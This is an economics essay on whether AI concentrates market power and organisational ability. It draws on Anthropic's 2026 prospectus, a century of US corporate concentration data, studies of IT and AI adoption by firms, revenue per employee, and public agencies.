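Before most of these events, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examined whether the supply of large AI models would become concentrated. It found fierce competition but also large economies of scale and scope. A company gains economies of scale when it spreads the cost of training over more customers. It gains economies of scope when it can make several products more cheaply than separate companies could, for example by using the same model to write code and answer legal questions.

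They had two worries about competition. One was market tipping, in which a small advantage attracts customers, who add to the advantage until one company has nearly the whole market. The other was vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, such as the chips, data centres, model and the products built on it.

No single developer has come to dominate the market so far, and the order of the leaders has changed. Anthropic ended 2025 behind OpenAI in annualised revenue. Sacra estimates that Anthropic had reached $65 billion by July 2026, while OpenAI was at a little over $40 billion a month later. The comparison is rough because the two companies may count sales through cloud providers differently. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic then lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter, partly because customers disliked some of its new models.

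Customers seem able to switch easily. Many companies use both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and move work to whichever model is better for the task. Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI had a competing product within two months. This evidence fits strong leakage much better than tipping. Tipping could still happen later, for instance if AI workers learned so much about a customer's business that replacing them became expensive.

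A handful of developers could take turns leading while the cost of training keeps everyone else out, so changes at the top don't mean that new companies can enter the market. In that case, supply would be concentrated even though no single company's lead was secure.

### What Anthropic's accounts add

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October 2026, which gives revenue, operating margins and customer concentration, is better evidence of these forces than outside estimates. American rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing, but part-year figures are usually unaudited, so most of the 2026 numbers are slightly less reliable. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, about half the $9 billion annualised rate at the end of that year, because sales grew so quickly.

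The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Of that, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable. The operating loss, from running the business, was $693 million.

The figures below, based on Sacra's profile, compare quarterly revenue with spending on compute. The compute figures for the first two quarters are calculated from the profile's totals and ratios.

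| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Between the first and second quarters, revenue rose by 144% and spending on compute by about 64%, as we would expect from a company with increasing returns. In the next quarter the pattern reversed, with revenue rising by 47% and spending on compute by about 78%. Higher prices for short-term compute explain part of the reversal, and some of the spending was for future models. Three quarters are too few to establish a trend, but they don't show a lead that pays for its own growth at an increasing rate.

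Adjusted operating margins, which exclude share-based pay and some charitable gifts, moved the same way, from −13% to 19% and then 15%. How much Anthropic earns on each job would be a better test of its pricing power, but the accounts don't separate compute for customers from compute for research clearly enough to show this.

Anthropic's customers have wide access to the same models but use them very unequally. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, no customer provided more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together provided about 25%. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year. They accounted for 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each, while the 40 million smaller customers spent about $230 each.

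### Owners, suppliers and competitors

Vertical integration has gone further than market tipping. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. Those companies also supply Anthropic's computing power and compete with it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could favour their own products through prices, sales incentives or access to computing power.

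Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic, with 14.7% and 13.7% after the share sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. They may therefore gain whether customers choose Claude or a rival model on the same cloud. But they don't control Anthropic, because a company owned by its seven founders holds 50.1% of the general vote and a separate trust elects a majority of the directors.

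Google has the most complete AI supply chain of its own. It designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and can put those models into its search engine, office software and phones. If compute became the main bottleneck, a company like this could supply itself first. It might stay powerful even if its model were a few months behind, because a slightly worse model running on many chips can do more work than a better model running on few.

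Developers are also moving into their customers' businesses, though that can drive customers to a rival. Sacra cites a *Forbes* report that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Spellbook could do that because another developer had a good enough model for sale. If the best model were a year ahead of the rest and its owner wanted to sell legal services, Spellbook would have much less choice.

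## What earlier computing did to the size of firms

Most organisations will rent or download AI rather than train it, and earlier computing is probably the closest precedent for them. Any firm could buy computers and business software, much as any firm can now rent a model, but large firms seem to have gained the most.

The usual explanation is that software and know-how are mostly fixed costs, which a large firm spreads over more sales. Suppose a stock-control system costs $10 million to develop and saves a retailer 1% of its sales each year. A retailer with sales of $5 billion saves $50 million a year and recovers the cost in less than three months. One with sales of $50 million would need 20 years, by which time the system would be obsolete. The large retailer can also use some of the saving to cut prices and win customers, so it gains even more from the next system.

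### A century of growing firms

American business was becoming more concentrated long before firms had computers. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitised tables that the US tax authority has published since 1918. They estimated the largest firms' share of assets from the number of firms and total assets in each size band. The top 1% held 70% of corporate assets in 1931 and 97% in 2018. Sales were less concentrated, but the share of the top 1% by sales still rose from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018.

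The timing differed between sectors. The table gives the average share of assets held by each sector's top 1%:

| Sector | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67% | 70% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 59% | 78% | 89% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 46% | 57% | 80% | 87% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 49% | 44% | 54% | 74% | 86% |

Most of the rise in concentration in manufacturing came before cheap computers, so computing can't be the whole explanation. A factory owner could already reuse designs and machinery in the 1930s. A shop or restaurant chain may have needed software before it could run hundreds of branches in the same way, which would explain why services and trade changed later. In a 2021 draft, Kwon and colleagues reported that concentration rose most in the industries, and at the times, with heavy investment in research and information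 technology (IT), but the published article leaves the cause open.

The United States had about 5.8 million corporations in 2010, so the top 1% in these figures was about 58,000 companies, and the top 0.1%, which held 88% of assets by 2018, was nearly 6,000. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the 20 or so largest firms tend to find weaker trends. The best evidence of concentration in a smaller group of firms comes from manufacturing, where the largest 100 firms held about 20% of assets in 1909 and over 50% by the 1970s.

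### Superstar firms

Economists call the most productive and fastest-growing firms in an industry "superstar firms". *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) uses US Economic Census records of individual firms since 1982 to study why workers' share of national income has fallen. It argues that globalisation or new technology moved sales towards superstar firms, which pay out a smaller part of their income in wages.

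Workers' share of an industry's income can fall even if every firm pays out the same share of its income as before. Suppose a superstar firm pays 50% of its income to workers and its competitors pay 70%. If the superstar earns 20% of the industry's income, workers get 66% of the total. If it grows to 50%, they get 60%. Autor and colleagues found that most of the actual fall in workers' share came from such shifts between firms, and that it was largest in the industries where concentration rose most.

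The largest firms' share of jobs has risen less than their share of sales or assets. According to Kwon and colleagues, the top 1% of firms by employment had 55% of jobs in 1979 and about 60% in the 2010s. These firms have some of the "scale without mass" that Ide and Talamàs' model predicts for firms with advanced AI.

A firm's rising share of sales shows that its ability has grown only if it won those sales by being better. It might instead have bought its competitors or kept new ones out. Two findings by Autor and colleagues support the first explanation. Productivity grew faster in the industries that were becoming more concentrated, and the average markup, the price a firm charges relative to its costs, rose more across the whole economy than at the typical firm. The markup finding suggests that customers moved to firms that already had high markups, not that every firm raised its prices.

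Profit data give little support to a simple account of growing market power. Kwon and colleagues found no long-run rise in profits as a share of sales. The top 1% of corporations were more profitable than the rest, but the gap didn't change noticeably over the century. But they say their data can't measure market power. A firm that became large through efficiency could also still use its size to keep competitors out.

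### National chains and local markets

National figures can misrepresent how much choice customers have. Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter (2019) point out in *Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* that a coffee shop in Manhattan doesn't compete with one in Seattle. In a discussion of their research, Decker (2020), an economist at the Federal Reserve, observes that much of the debate about concentration still relies on national data.

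An invented example shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions. Ten equal towns each have one hardware shop. A chain then opens a store in every town and takes half the sales. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index changes as follows:

| Market | Before the chain | After the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Each town | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| The whole country | 1,000 | 2,750 |

Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found that between 1990 and 2014, concentration across much of the American economy rose nationally but fell in local markets. When one of an industry's top firms opened a new site, local concentration fell and stayed lower for at least seven years. Leaving out the top firm in each industry weakened both trends, so these firms helped drive national concentration up and local concentration down.

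Local figures are better for judging prices and choice, but national figures matter more for concentration of ability, because a chain with a thousand stores is one organisation however many competitors each store has. The distinction may matter less for work that AI delivers online, since customers in every town can choose from the same sellers.

### Why cheaper computing favoured large firms

*Information Technology and Returns to Scale* (Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard, 2024) uses detailed records of French firms, including their spending on hardware and software, and finds that larger firms used IT more intensively than smaller firms in the same industry. This suggests that software is not purely a fixed cost. If it were, every firm would pay the same amount, and large firms would spend a smaller share of their budgets on it.

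Lashkari and colleagues argue that IT helps firms deal with the organisational limits that Coase and others described. A firm with three employees gets little from software that tracks who is doing what, while a firm with 30,000 can hardly operate without it. As a firm grows, extra IT therefore becomes more valuable relative to other inputs.

If large firms spend a larger share of their costs on IT, a fall in its price helps them more than small firms, even if everyone pays the same price. Suppose IT makes up 2% of a small firm's costs and 4% of a large firm's. If its price halves, the small firm saves 1% of its costs and the large firm saves 2%, before either buys any more. If the large firm uses its saving to expand, it has reason to buy still more IT.

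Lashkari and colleagues put this effect into a model of the French economy and calculated that the fall in IT prices after 1990 explains about half of the rise in market concentration and about half of the shift of sales towards firms with low labour shares. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how firms would have behaved if prices hadn't fallen.

Buying technology often costs less than adapting a company to it. Rock gives the example of a system that runs a company's purchasing, stock and accounts. The hardware and software might cost $10 million, but redesigning the company's work around them could cost another $100 million. Economists call the result of such spending "digital capital", which includes new procedures and employees' skills as well as software.

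*Digital Capital and Superstar Firms* (Tambe, Hitt and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much digital capital firms had accumulated, using data on their investment in IT workers from 1990 to 2016. By 2016 it made up at least 25% of the firms' assets. It was much more concentrated than their other assets, and a small group of superstar firms held a disproportionate amount. Firms that accumulated more digital capital also tended to be more productive about three years later.

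Digital capital is difficult to value because firms can't buy most of it ready-made. Its estimated price peaked around 2000, during the dot-com boom, so investors' optimism may affect the estimates. The later rise in productivity is more reassuring, since optimism alone wouldn't make a firm more productive.

Digital capital is also hard to copy. A summary from the research institute Brookings compares it to a factory, because a competitor who obtained the blueprints would still have to build the plant. Similarly, a small firm that knew exactly how Walmart manages its stock would still have to build its own digital capital. However, part of the cost grows with the size of the firm, because a company with 100,000 employees has far more people to retrain than a company with 100.

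### AI before ChatGPT

Firms also used AI in the 2010s, mainly to make predictions from large amounts of data. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, measured each firm's investment in AI by counting its AI specialists. They first used job advertisements to identify skills closely related to AI. Of the advertisements listing TensorFlow, a software toolkit for machine learning, 90% also listed a core AI skill, compared with 0.3% of those listing Microsoft Office. They then searched employees' résumés for the 67 terms most closely related to AI.

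AI specialists rose from 0.04% of employees at listed American companies in 2007 to 0.29% in 2018. Babina and colleagues compared 1,052 of these companies, all outside the technology sector, between 2010 and 2018. A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's share of AI specialists was associated with about 19.5% of additional sales growth over the eight years, or roughly 2% a year.

The gain depended on how large the company already was. The table shows the extra growth that went with the same rise in AI specialists, after allowing for other differences between the companies:

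| Company's size in 2010 | Sales | Employment | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | 0% | −2% | 1% |
| Middle third | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Largest third | 20% | 18% | 24% |

None of the figures for the smallest third is statistically different from zero. But the middle third did almost as well as the largest, and leaving out the largest 5% of companies barely changed the overall result. This looks more like a minimum size for benefiting from AI than an advantage that keeps growing with size. Even the smallest third were listed companies, so the study can't show what AI did for a typical small business.

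Industries that invested more in AI became slightly more concentrated. A rise of one standard deviation in an industry's share of AI specialists was associated with an increase of about 120 points on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and 1.4 percentage points in the largest firm's market share. Both results are statistically weak after controlling for the industry's initial size and wages. They also cover only listed companies, although census data that included private firms showed a larger rise in the index.

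### Did AI make these companies grow?

Babina and colleagues tested whether growth had caused the investment in AI, since successful companies can afford more specialists. Companies that invested more had not been growing faster beforehand, and their sales pulled ahead only two or three years after the investment. The results also held when the researchers controlled for growth between 2000 and 2008 and for spending on other technologies.

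Their strongest test used the shortage of AI graduates. Some companies had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research, before businesses had much interest in it. When demand for AI specialists rose sharply after 2012, these companies could hire them more easily, an advantage that had little to do with the companies' recent growth. They invested more in AI and then grew faster. These companies could still differ from others in other ways, but the researchers allowed for the most obvious ones, such as whether the universities were strong in computer science generally.

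AI probably helped these companies grow, but it didn't make them measurably more productive. Sales per worker stayed about the same, and costs rose in line with sales. The companies registered more trademarks and product patents, so AI seems to have helped them develop new products, which they then hired people to make and sell. This makes the study hard to cite as evidence of increasing returns, which should raise output by more than inputs. Sales figures can miss some gains, though, such as lower prices for customers.

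Babina and colleagues also describe a feedback loop, in which large companies invest more in AI and AI makes them larger. The loop seems weak, judging by their figures. A company with 8.2 times the sales of another in 2010 raised its share of AI specialists by about 0.23 standard deviations more than the smaller company did. If AI had its average effect, that difference would add about 4.5% to the larger company's sales over eight years and extend its lead from 8.2 times to 8.5 times. The calculation understates how far the smallest companies fell behind, because they gained nothing from the AI they had.

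More recent research does find higher productivity. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, studied 2,600 listed American firms with patents between 2011 and 2021, and measured adoption by when a firm installed AI products. They calculate that AI raised productivity by 8.87% at the firms that adopted it and lowered it by 0.7% at the others, widening the gap by nearly 10%. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they cover different firms and years. Installed products may also be a better guide to whether a firm was using AI than the number of specialists it employed.

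### When firms can rent the specialist

In the 2010s, companies mostly built their own AI with in-house specialists and data. Babina and colleagues argue that even purchased AI software needed skilled staff to make it work. Their test using university graduates works only because those graduates were scarce. A small firm can now rent a capable model and instruct it in ordinary language, so one of the main advantages large companies had in the 2010s is now much weaker.

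The advantage of having more data may last longer, because a rented model can't replace data such as a biotechnology firm's large private collection of molecular samples. Babina and colleagues give that example, and suspect that the data advantage explains why larger companies gained more.

Renting a model also doesn't reorganise a firm. In Rock's example, free hardware and software would have cut the bill from $110 million to $100 million. AI workers might do some of the redesign, which earlier software couldn't, and that would help firms that can't afford consultants. But employees would still have to learn the new procedures, and managers would have to agree on them.

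The French research suggests that a fall in the price of AI will help large firms more than small ones if large firms spend a higher share of their budgets on it, as they did with IT. It will narrow the gap if small firms spend the higher share.

The growth in jobs is the result least likely to recur with AI workers. Companies that invested in AI in the 2010s hired people almost as fast as their sales grew, but a firm with good AI workers could expand by running more copies of them. The delay before any gains seems more likely to recur, because it probably came from the time firms needed to develop products and reorganise. If the delay is still two to three years, a firm that began using AI agents in 2025 may not show the full effect until 2027 or 2028.

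## What firm data from 2025 and 2026 show

Surveys and company records show which firms use AI, and some studies compare these firms' sales, productivity and staff numbers with those of other firms. The full effects of AI agents may be yet to come.

### Which firms use AI

In early 2025, 11% of American firms with 250 or more employees used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in *AI Can Improve US Small Business Productivity* (2025), a report by the technology policy think tank ITIF. Firms with one to four employees had the next highest rate, at 7%. Perhaps the owner of a tiny firm can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, while a firm with 50 employees needs rules and training but has nobody to organise them.

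*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses extra questions about AI that the Census Bureau added to the same survey. It reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of the business between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms had 32% of all employees, which implies that the average user had about 2.1 times as many employees as the average non-user. The earlier figures seem to cover only AI used to produce goods or services, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how fast adoption grew.

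*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia in the same three months and found that 69% of firms used AI. Differences between countries probably explain little of the gap between 18% and 69%. The measured adoption rate depends heavily on who responds and what counts as use, and Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

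The surveys agree that larger firms are more likely to use AI. In Europe, *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that small and medium-sized firms lagged behind larger ones in AI use in every country studied between 2021 and 2025. The gap may be closing in the United States. *AI in Business*, from the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, reports that small firms have recently been catching up. In a New York Fed survey, 46% of small firms used AI by October 2026 (Hale, 2026, *Small businesses that adopt AI are more optimistic about growth*).

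A count of users doesn't show how much they use AI. More than two-thirds of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* used it themselves in a typical week, but for an average of only 1.5 hours. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, measured use from the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations. All five researchers worked for OpenAI or were its paid contractors. They compared 417 listed American companies that had adopted the product with 11,784 that apparently hadn't:

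| Median in 2024 | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Research and development | $113 million | $10 million |
| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million |

Companies in the top 5% of their industry by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt than the others. But among adopters, larger companies used the product less per employee, whether measured by messages, active users or tokens. Ramp (2026), which provides company cards and bill payment, similarly found that small businesses adopted AI less often, but those that did tended to spend more on it for their size.

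Adoption rates therefore probably overstate how far ahead large firms are. But neither data set is complete. Some of the "non-adopters" of ChatGPT Enterprise may use a competitor's product, and most small firms are neither listed on a stock exchange nor customers of Ramp.

Large firms' lead may also be temporary. In an unfinished draft, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) model an economy in which AI first favours large established firms, then reduces their market share as more firms adopt it. If they are right, early data could show ability concentrating in large firms shortly before it starts to spread.

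### Most firms report no effect yet

In *Firm Data on AI*, more than 90% of executives said that AI hadn't affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it hadn't affected sales per employee. They expected larger but still modest effects over the next three years, averaging 1.4% higher productivity, 0.8% more output and 0.7% fewer jobs. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%. Executives at larger firms expected bigger gains than those at smaller ones, which would widen the gap between firms if the forecasts are right.

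These answers are good evidence about the typical firm but very weak evidence about concentration. Suppose an economy has 1,000 firms with equal output, and AI makes ten of them a hundred times more productive while doing nothing for the other 990. In a survey, 99% of firms would truthfully report no effect, yet the ten would produce about half of all output. A survey of 6,000 firms could easily miss the few with large gains.

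*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that adoption among 500 of the largest American companies more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022. At companies that built AI deeply into their business, profits fell at first and later rose, a pattern called a "J-curve", but the effect on productivity was small.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the software vendor Larridin studied 564 companies using regulatory filings, job advertisements and Larridin's own scores. Help Net Security's *When companies get specific about AI, revenue growth looks different* (2026) reports that companies whose filings described their AI most specifically grew revenue 8 percentage points faster than those with the vaguest descriptions. The detail could be a result of the growth, because a company whose AI project succeeded has more to describe. None of the study's measures of AI adoption was associated with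 higher operating margins.

### Small sellers with a platform's AI

Some of the strongest evidence that small firms can gain from AI comes from Chinese online retail. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that added generative AI to its sellers' software in 2024. The tools used central models and data from the whole platform, so sellers could use them without building anything.

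Market Business News' *Shared AI tools were linked to higher sales for small online sellers* describes a study that compared sellers that adopted shared AI tools with similar sellers that didn't, before and after adoption. Among firms selling less than 5 million yuan (about $700,000) a year, adoption was associated with a 51.6% rise in monthly sales. Orders rose by 47.0%, so each order was worth only about 3% more, and nearly all of the gain came from selling to more people or more often. Adopters wrote more about their products, changed their listings more often and spent less staff time on each order. The smallest firms had the largest percentage gains.

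Firms with few staff gained a great deal from tools they rented, as we'd expect if AI spreads ability. But some of their extra sales may have come from other sellers on the same platform. If adopters and non-adopters each sold 100 units, and customers buying 20 of those units switched to adopters, adopters would sell 120 and non-adopters 80. Adopters would then be 50% ahead, although total sales hadn't changed. This kind of gain shrinks for each adopter as more sellers adopt the tools.

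Sellers also chose whether to adopt AI, and those who did may have been more ambitious and about to grow anyway. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using randomised experiments on an online retail platform in 2023 and 2024. The experiments tested AI in seven customer-facing parts of the business, and the effects on sales ranged from nothing to 16.3%. The later study, which involved two of the same researchers, estimated an effect more than three times the largest of these. Its sellers had a whole set of tools, which may explain part of the difference, but self-selection probably explains some of it too.

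Even if the gains are real, they depend on a platform that owns the models and the pooled data and could raise its fees or favour its own shops.

Preliminary findings in CITP's *AI Trade and Firm Dynamics* suggest that AI mainly raises domestic sales at smaller firms and exports at larger ones.

A firm's existing skill may matter more than its size. In the Kenyan experiment with an AI adviser, high performers' revenue and profits rose by 15%, while those of struggling businesses fell by nearly 10%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. The struggling owners followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to reject it. If a strong business had previously earned twice as much profit as a weak one, these changes would raise the ratio to about 2.6.

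### Firms with elite specialists

Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* that large technology companies have not hired most of the best AI researchers. We might expect otherwise, because these companies can outbid almost anyone for them.

The study began with about 2,000 scientists who were among the most cited 0.2% in their branches of AI. It then traced about 22,000 of their doctoral students and junior researchers who looked for jobs in the United States, and matched them to the listed companies that hired them. These students and researchers went to a wide range of industries, and the largest technology companies didn't hire a disproportionate share of them.

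Companies that hired elite graduates became 8–13% more productive, and the gain grew over time. Productivity here means output relative to all of a company's inputs, so hiring more people or buying more machines doesn't automatically raise it. Companies that can attract these graduates may already have been improving for other reasons, but productivity also rose after companies produced AI patents, which the researchers take as evidence that AI innovation caused some of the gain. Their data was still incomplete for three of the ten branches of AI.

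The share of AI specialists who join the top tenth of firms is rising. This is consistent with the result above, because a tenth of all firms includes far more companies than the few called "big tech".

*Canaries in the Gold Mine*, a more recent paper by Babina and others, also links AI specialists to productivity. ITIF reports that companies whose share of AI specialists rose one standard deviation faster had 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker between 2018 and 2024, and 7.5 points more growth in productivity. Babina's earlier study found no such gain for the 2010s, so companies may have needed several years to learn to use their specialists well.

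A gain of 7.5 points over six years is about 1.2 points a year. At that rate, the company would be about 27% ahead after twenty years. That advantage would be valuable, but it would grow much too slowly for one firm to overtake a whole industry.

### Revenue per employee

On 24 October 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, compared the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla) with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. According to Tom's Hardware's *Big Tech is cashing in on AI*, revenue per worker and profit margins were rising at the seven but flat at the rest. Slok concluded that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology.

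The comparison seems to show a few firms pulling away, but AI agents can't explain the whole trend because the comparison starts in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Several of the seven also sell chips, computing power or AI models to everyone else. When a bank rents more computing power from Microsoft, Microsoft's revenue rises even if the bank gets nothing useful from it. The study by Carnegie Mellon and Larridin found a similar split between sellers and users. Shares in companies that supplied AI infrastructure rose about 32 percentage points more than those of similar companies over four months, while signs that a company was using AI did not predict its share price.

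Moggi's more basic objection, in *The AI Regime* (2026), is that a company can raise its revenue per employee by charging more, without producing more. Suppose a software company with 1,000 employees sells 10 million licences at $50 each, or $500,000 per employee. If it doubles the price and sells 10% fewer licences, revenue per employee rises to $900,000. Moggi argues that the high figures at leading AI companies largely reflect this kind of pricing power and those companies' control of models and infrastructure that others need.

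Conversely, strong competition can keep revenue per worker flat even when AI raises output. Suppose each worker at a claims-handling company deals with 1,000 claims a year at $100 each. AI doubles the number to 2,000, but competitors have the same AI and the price falls to $50. Revenue per worker is still $100,000, so Slok's comparison would show no benefit. Flat revenue at the 493 companies is therefore weaker evidence against AI than he suggests.

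Moggi's approximate figures for five of the seven companies show another problem. The last column is calculated from the other two:

| Company | Revenue | Employees | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $130 billion | 65,000 | $2.0 million |
| Nvidia | $60 billion | 30,000 | $2.0 million |
| Alphabet | $300 billion | 190,000 | $1.6 million |
| Microsoft | $210 billion | 220,000 | $0.95 million |
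| Amazon | $500 billion | 1,500,000 | $0.33 million |

Amazon comes last because it employs so many warehouse and delivery workers. If it moved them to a separate company and paid that company for the same work, its revenue per employee would jump, but it would have less ability of its own. Concentration of ability depends on how much an organisation can do in total, which revenue per employee doesn't show.

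Moggi's paper is mainly conceptual and doesn't measure how much of the revenue comes from high prices. To find out, researchers would need to separate prices from quantities, for example by checking whether Nvidia earned more because it sold more computing power or charged more for it. It would also help to subtract what a company buys from its suppliers, which leaves the value the company itself adds.

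### Fewer employees, more AI workers

AI might allow start-ups to stay small. Chatterji and colleagues cite Kim and Koning's 2026 research on "AI-native" start-ups, which build their business around AI from the beginning. Compared with similar firms, these start-ups have fewer employees, fewer layers of management and a larger share of engineers.

Headcount leaves out AI workers, so a firm with fewer employees than its competitor may still be able to do more work. Suppose an ordinary start-up has 20 employees, and an AI-native competitor has 15 employees and 40 AI workers that each do half as much as a person. If the competitor's employees and AI workers combine their work without loss, they can do the work of 35 people, which is 75% more than the ordinary start-up can do, with 25% fewer employees.

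Headcount can also rise when a firm uses more AI. Ramp matched its records of AI spending at 21,599 American firms with data on their workforces. Firms that adopted AI had 10.2% more employees two years later, and all of this growth came from those that spent heavily per employee in their first three months. Entry-level jobs at the heavy spenders grew by 12%. Ramp compared them with similar firms, but a growing firm has more reason to hire and more money for AI, so AI may not have caused all the growth. Ramp, which says it helps businesses grow, published the results in a press release.

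Many firms use AI to avoid hiring, which does not show up as a fall in headcount. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that six in ten small businesses that use AI say it lets them produce more without adding staff. These businesses were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off. Only 2% of the firms in the Census survey reported cutting jobs because of AI, but Bonney and colleagues found that employment tended to fall at firms that built AI into their operations and invested in it.

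A firm could double its ability while its headcount fell, rose or stayed the same. Headcount was a reasonable guide to ability when people did nearly all the work, but it becomes less reliable as AI workers do more of it.

### Studies from before AI agents

Most of these studies measured AI that helps a person with a task, not AI workers that carry out jobs themselves. Coding agents became widely available only in 2025, and many of the studies use older data:

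| Study | Period | Does it cover agents? |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF, on Babina's newer research | 2018–2024 | Hardly at all |
| Fang and colleagues | 2023–2024 | No |
| Barwick and colleagues | Tools introduced in 2024 | Probably not |
| Baviskar and colleagues | Careers up to 2025 at the latest | Hardly at all |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Three years to the winter of 2025–26 | Only near the end |
| Chatterji and colleagues | January 2024 to March 2026 | A little |

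Even the newest of these datasets provides little evidence about agents. ChatGPT Enterprise customers produced about seven times as many tokens in March 2026 as in June 2025, but the vast majority came from ordinary ChatGPT use. People mostly used it for writing, communication and combining information.

Agents, unlike assistants, could let a firm grow without hiring. If a company has 1,000 employees and an assistant makes each of them 20% more productive, it gains the equivalent of 200 people, and it needs more employees to gain more. Small effects from assistants are therefore poor evidence that agents will have small effects. But agents' effects may still be small, because agents face the same slow steps that kept much faster coding from producing many more software releases.

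### Measuring ability directly

The best direct evidence so far is data on firms' spending. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that 55.9% of the businesses it tracks paid for AI in September 2026, but that 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. On those figures, the average firm in the top 1% spends about 400 times as much as the average firm in the other 99%.

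Jobs are less concentrated. The 1% of American firms with the most employees had about 60% of them in the 2010s. But the two figures aren't comparable enough to show that AI work is gathering in fewer organisations than human work has, because Ramp's customers aren't typical American firms. Some of the biggest spenders may also be companies like Cursor, which buy access to models and sell the results on, so much of the ability they pay for goes to their customers.

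Spending per employee gives a rough idea of how many AI workers the heaviest users have. The top 1% spent $9,568 per employee per month, or about $115,000 a year. At $20,000 a year per AI worker, the invented figure used earlier, that would pay for nearly six per employee. A firm of 100 people could then have about 600 AI workers and still count as a small business.

Spending is an imperfect measure of AI use because prices change. The top 1% of firms spent 3.1% less per employee in September than in July, although they used more tokens. Ramp attributes the drop in spending mainly to lower prices and more efficient models.

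Tokens have problems too, since one model may need far more of them than another for the same job. The three invented firms below get different amounts of work from AI:

| Firm | Monthly payments to AI companies | Tokens | Finished jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents the best model | $1 million | 50 billion | 100,000 |
| Rents a cheaper model | $500,000 | 100 billion | 80,000 |
| Runs an open-weight model on its own computers | $0 | 100 billion | 80,000 |

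The first firm has 67% of the spending, 20% of the tokens and 38% of the finished jobs. Of the three, finished jobs are the closest measure of ability but also the hardest to compare, because one job may be a short email and another a new drug.

Token records for individual firms would still be a great improvement. Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu studied 380 trillion tokens to see which companies' shares rise and fall with total AI use. But they didn't track how many tokens each company used (Yellowstone Public Radio, *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age*, 2026). Their results show which companies investors expect to benefit, and investors can be badly wrong.

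Babina warns in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that studies can reach different conclusions because their data captures different things, such as inventing AI or using it, and building it in-house or buying it. A study of concentration would need to measure, for the same organisations, the number of employees, how many AI workers run at a typical moment, which models they use and how much work they finish. Researchers could then calculate the share held by the top ten or hundred organisations each year. If that share kept rising and the same organisations stayed at the top, ability would be concentrating as expected if returns compound. If the share rose but the top organisations kept changing, a lead would be valuable but hard to keep.

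The records would also have to include the AI that developers run for themselves. Anthropic's roughly 30,000 internal agents, for example, don't appear on any customer's bill.

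## Government bureaucracies

Sales and profits are poor measures of what a tax office or a benefits agency can do, because most public bodies don't sell their services. There may also be no other provider, so they can survive bad performance. Magesh, Martin and colleagues note in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) that the share of benefits American unemployment offices paid on time fell from 90% to 52% when the pandemic brought a flood of claims. Claimants couldn't take their claims elsewhere, as customers of a slow shop could.

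### No rivals and no profit

In Imas and colleagues' model, an outsider replaces any giant firm that charges too much. No outsider can replace a tax office, and it doesn't face bankruptcy, which Branwen treats as the outside test of a firm. Voters can remove a government, but they judge it on everything it does and may never hear that one agency's AI works badly. A public body could therefore gather a lot of ability without outperforming anyone, or waste it for years without a better organisation replacing it.

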